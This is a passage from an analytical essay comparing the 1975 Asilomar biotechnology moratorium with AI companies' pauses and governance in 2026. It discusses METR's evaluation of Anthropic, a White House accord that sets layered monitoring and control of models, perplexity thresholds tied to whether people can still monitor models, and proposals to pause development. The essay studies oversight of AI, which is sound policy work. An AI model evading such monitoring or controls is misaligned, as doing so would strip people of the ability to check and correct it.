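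METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data at the company's invitation. It estimated that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Even if a company working at double speed stopped all its research for six weeks, it would still make about 77% more progress in a year than before. METR published its estimate before Amodei announced the delay, so the estimate does not show that Anthropic broke a promise.

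In a November statement reported in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI said that its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. The biologists, by contrast, could at least assume that their colleagues had read the same letter.

The pauses of 2026 show that an AI company will sometimes accept a short delay without any assurance from its rivals, which would not happen in a strict prisoner's dilemma. The companies have not agreed to a shared halt, so nobody has seen whether they would keep to one.

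### Rules from a single meeting

Quartz called the safe growth of biotechnology after 1975 "a model to which the AI field could well aspire". The biologists at Asilomar had agreed on the outline of their safety rules in four days.

The nearest AI equivalent was a signing at the White House on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and each undertook to set up four layers of control:

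1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do, particularly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and keep them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The signatories agreed on who should check their safeguards but not on how safe a model had to be. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord sets up no common auditor or testing method. The companies are to meet regularly to develop standards. Like the 2017 principles, the accord does not specify which safeguards a particular system needs.

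Two months later, OpenAI suggested how the companies might develop a common scale. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that there was reason to "place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Before passing each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The first threshold would focus on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

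OpenAI wanted to base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed this a week earlier, when a report on AI speeding up AI research had alarmed many in the industry, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the words that actually came next. If a model gave one correct word a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a developer would cross a threshold when its model's perplexity fell below an agreed level.

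The biologists also matched safeguards to a scale, but it ranked experiments by how much harm they might do, whereas perplexity measures how well a model predicts. A company could strengthen or weaken a model's safeguards without changing its perplexity score.

Pachocki conceded that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI calculates its scores from its own internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. The proposal leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check it and what would happen to a company that ignored it. Amodei welcomed the measure as a step towards a common one. But by December 2026 the companies were discussing what to measure, a question the biologists had roughly settled before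 they voted.

### Governments that adopt what experts propose

Kathleen Hall Jamieson and her fellow editors thought the 1975 conference had shown the importance of "transparency and self-regulation", and they traced the NIH's safety framework to it. Their account encourages scientists to think that if they agree on good rules, a government will adopt them.

In September 2026 the US government rejected the AI leaders' main request. Trump, who was worried about competition with China, said that "whoever wins with AI wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that industries could "self-regulate" and that rushing into regulation would mean losing the race to China. Vice President JD Vance argued that the companies already had the power to prevent bad outcomes. "If you're building Frankenstein," he said, "stop." But the companies' leaders had said they could stop safely only if they all did so together.

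Other politicians were more receptive. The Week reports that House Democrats wanted to cancel a recess to pass AI regulations, and that the Republican senator John Kennedy proposed making companies build a "kill switch" into their models.

The White House accord adopted some of the experts' proposals. Amodei wrote that it advocated steps similar to his plan for outside evaluators, although the signatories promised independent assessments but not the "employee-like access" he wanted. He also welcomed a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But the four layers of control do not limit how fast companies make their models more capable. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

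The accord is not a law, but its signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Two months later Amodei was asking for legislation, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to develop its successor.

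The NIH adopted safeguards that let research continue, and it did not impose the moratorium. Anyone who expected the government to support a slowdown because of 1975 had therefore misread the precedent. In both 1976 and 2026, officials accepted safety checks that allowed work to go on. However, the NIH could withhold grants from scientists who ignored its rules, and the White House accord includes no such penalty.

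### Evidence that 1975 influenced AI

AI researchers and officials could have done all this without thinking about the biologists. To show that the conference influenced them, a historian would need evidence beyond the resemblance.

A newspaper comparison is the weakest evidence of the story's influence, because it shows only that a writer knew the story and expected readers to find it useful. A venue chosen for its history is somewhat better evidence, because it shows that the story affected the organisers. Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman chose theirs for that reason in 2009, but their panel proposed neither a halt nor rules for laboratories.

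Copying the form of the event is stronger evidence that the story influenced people. The Napa meeting on genome editing followed the 1975 template and preceded a call for a moratorium, so the story probably affected what people did afterwards. But the field was biology, and two of the 1975 organisers joined the call.

In AI, the best evidence concerns graded safeguards. In 2023, Anthropic loosely modelled the AI Safety Levels in its first Responsible Scaling Policy on the US government's biosafety levels. Supporters of the 2025 entreaty on AI and biotechnology also modelled their data access levels on biosafety levels. Only part of the credit belongs to the 1975 conference, because laboratories that handled dangerous pathogens were already using air locks and exit showers before then.

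There is much less evidence that the conference influenced the decisions to slow down in 2026. Amodei took his precedents from elsewhere. He may well know the story, since he is a former biologist, but that doesn't show that it influenced him.

A document written before a decision could settle whether the comparison influenced it. If an early draft of the AI employees' letter had asked only for government research, and the next draft added a promise to defer certain experiments after somebody circulated the biologists' 1974 letter, the drafts would show what changed and why. Interviews given years later would be less reliable, since people may like to connect their choices with a famous precedent. Distinctive similarities to the 1974 letter would also help. If several companies named two types of training experiment and deferred them until a meeting on a fixed date, that letter would be a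 more likely source than banking supervision or missile treaties.

### Uses that do not depend on similarity

A comparison can be useful even if it has not yet changed a decision. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use the history of nuclear technology to draw lessons for AI. It argues that the analogy is used for several purposes that do not require the two technologies to be closely similar. This is a reply to critics, who often object that the technologies are too different because nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy, consists largely of software that is hard to detect, and comes mainly from private companies. The 1975 Asilomar conference can serve the same purposes, but not equally well.

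| Purpose | Nuclear example | Counterpart from the 1970s |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying concepts | Deterrence, adapted as "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals hold back because each could attack the other's AI systems | Levels of containment, adapted as levels of access to biological data |
| Warning against mistakes | The Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve American dominance | An agenda that left out weapons and gave the public no say |
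| Making ambitious proposals seem thinkable | Statesmen's serious discussion of giving up national control of the bomb | A halt that competing laboratories kept |

The biologists' example is strongest for the last purpose, because scientists carried out the moratorium, whereas the Baruch Plan failed and shows only that powerful people once took a radical proposal seriously. The conference supplies fewer concepts. Biologists produced a vocabulary for laboratory safety, but no theory comparable to the large body of work on how nuclear rivals behave, so commentators who wanted to explain the AI companies' rivalry had to borrow the prisoner's dilemma from elsewhere.

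Nuclear history contains warnings about a problem the biologists hardly faced. One study in the review concludes that countries will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in a rival's technological lead. The Baruch Plan is therefore an awkward precedent for Amodei, who wants democracies to keep as large a lead as possible while they seek an agreement with China.

Hatz's defence of analogies does not justify the four expectations. Predicting that AI companies will keep a promise because biologists did requires the two groups to be alike in whatever made the biologists keep theirs. Without that likeness, the moratorium can still show that a halt is possible, and the differences between the cases can help identify what AI lacks. Hatz also relays warnings that history cannot be rerun without the event, and that a single case may mislead.

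Hatz's review left out works that made no recommendations for AI governance, so it was less likely to include authors who studied nuclear history and found nothing useful. The review is good evidence of how scholars use an analogy, but it cannot show whether the analogy improves their recommendations or whether officials follow them.

### False confidence and false despair

People who take the usual story of 1975 to mean that the biologists simply governed themselves may put too much trust in a company's promise. Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know the delay had taken place. Outsiders did not see the original schedule, will not see pretraining begin, and must let the company decide when its security is good enough.

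The same blog post offers some evidence that the delay was real. In October, Anthropic had told prospective investors in its share prospectus that it was delaying the pretraining of a new model "for more than a month". The blogger believes this because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk under securities law. If that is right, the legal risk is one of the better reasons to trust this voluntary measure.

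Outside evaluators can help, but they depend on the company. Anthropic gave METR sensitive data and then redacted much of the report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster.

Investors' reactions do not establish how costly the delay was. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day. According to Martin, AI shares had fallen in September after the first calls for a slowdown.

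The opposite mistake is to conclude that restraint is hopeless because AI companies are unlike the biologists. The Conversation contrasts scientific rivals with commercial ones, but readers who imagine the biologists as selfless and united will overestimate the difference. The biologists were neither, and their moratorium still held. OpenAI and Anthropic also held back briefly in 2026, somewhat to their own detriment.

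Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group, shows that people can doubt the companies' goodwill without giving up on restraint. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international agreement. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. His plan is far more demanding than the biologists' seven-month halt, but because it depends on a treaty, it could work even if companies would never restrain themselves voluntarily.

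False confidence was probably the more dangerous mistake in late 2026, because the US government was leaving companies to regulate themselves. The biologists' example had little to do with that policy. Trump and Johnson defended it by pointing to China, and Martin traces the industry's fatalism about a pause to the belief that someone will eventually build any technology that can be built. A more accurate history of 1975 would not rebut either argument.
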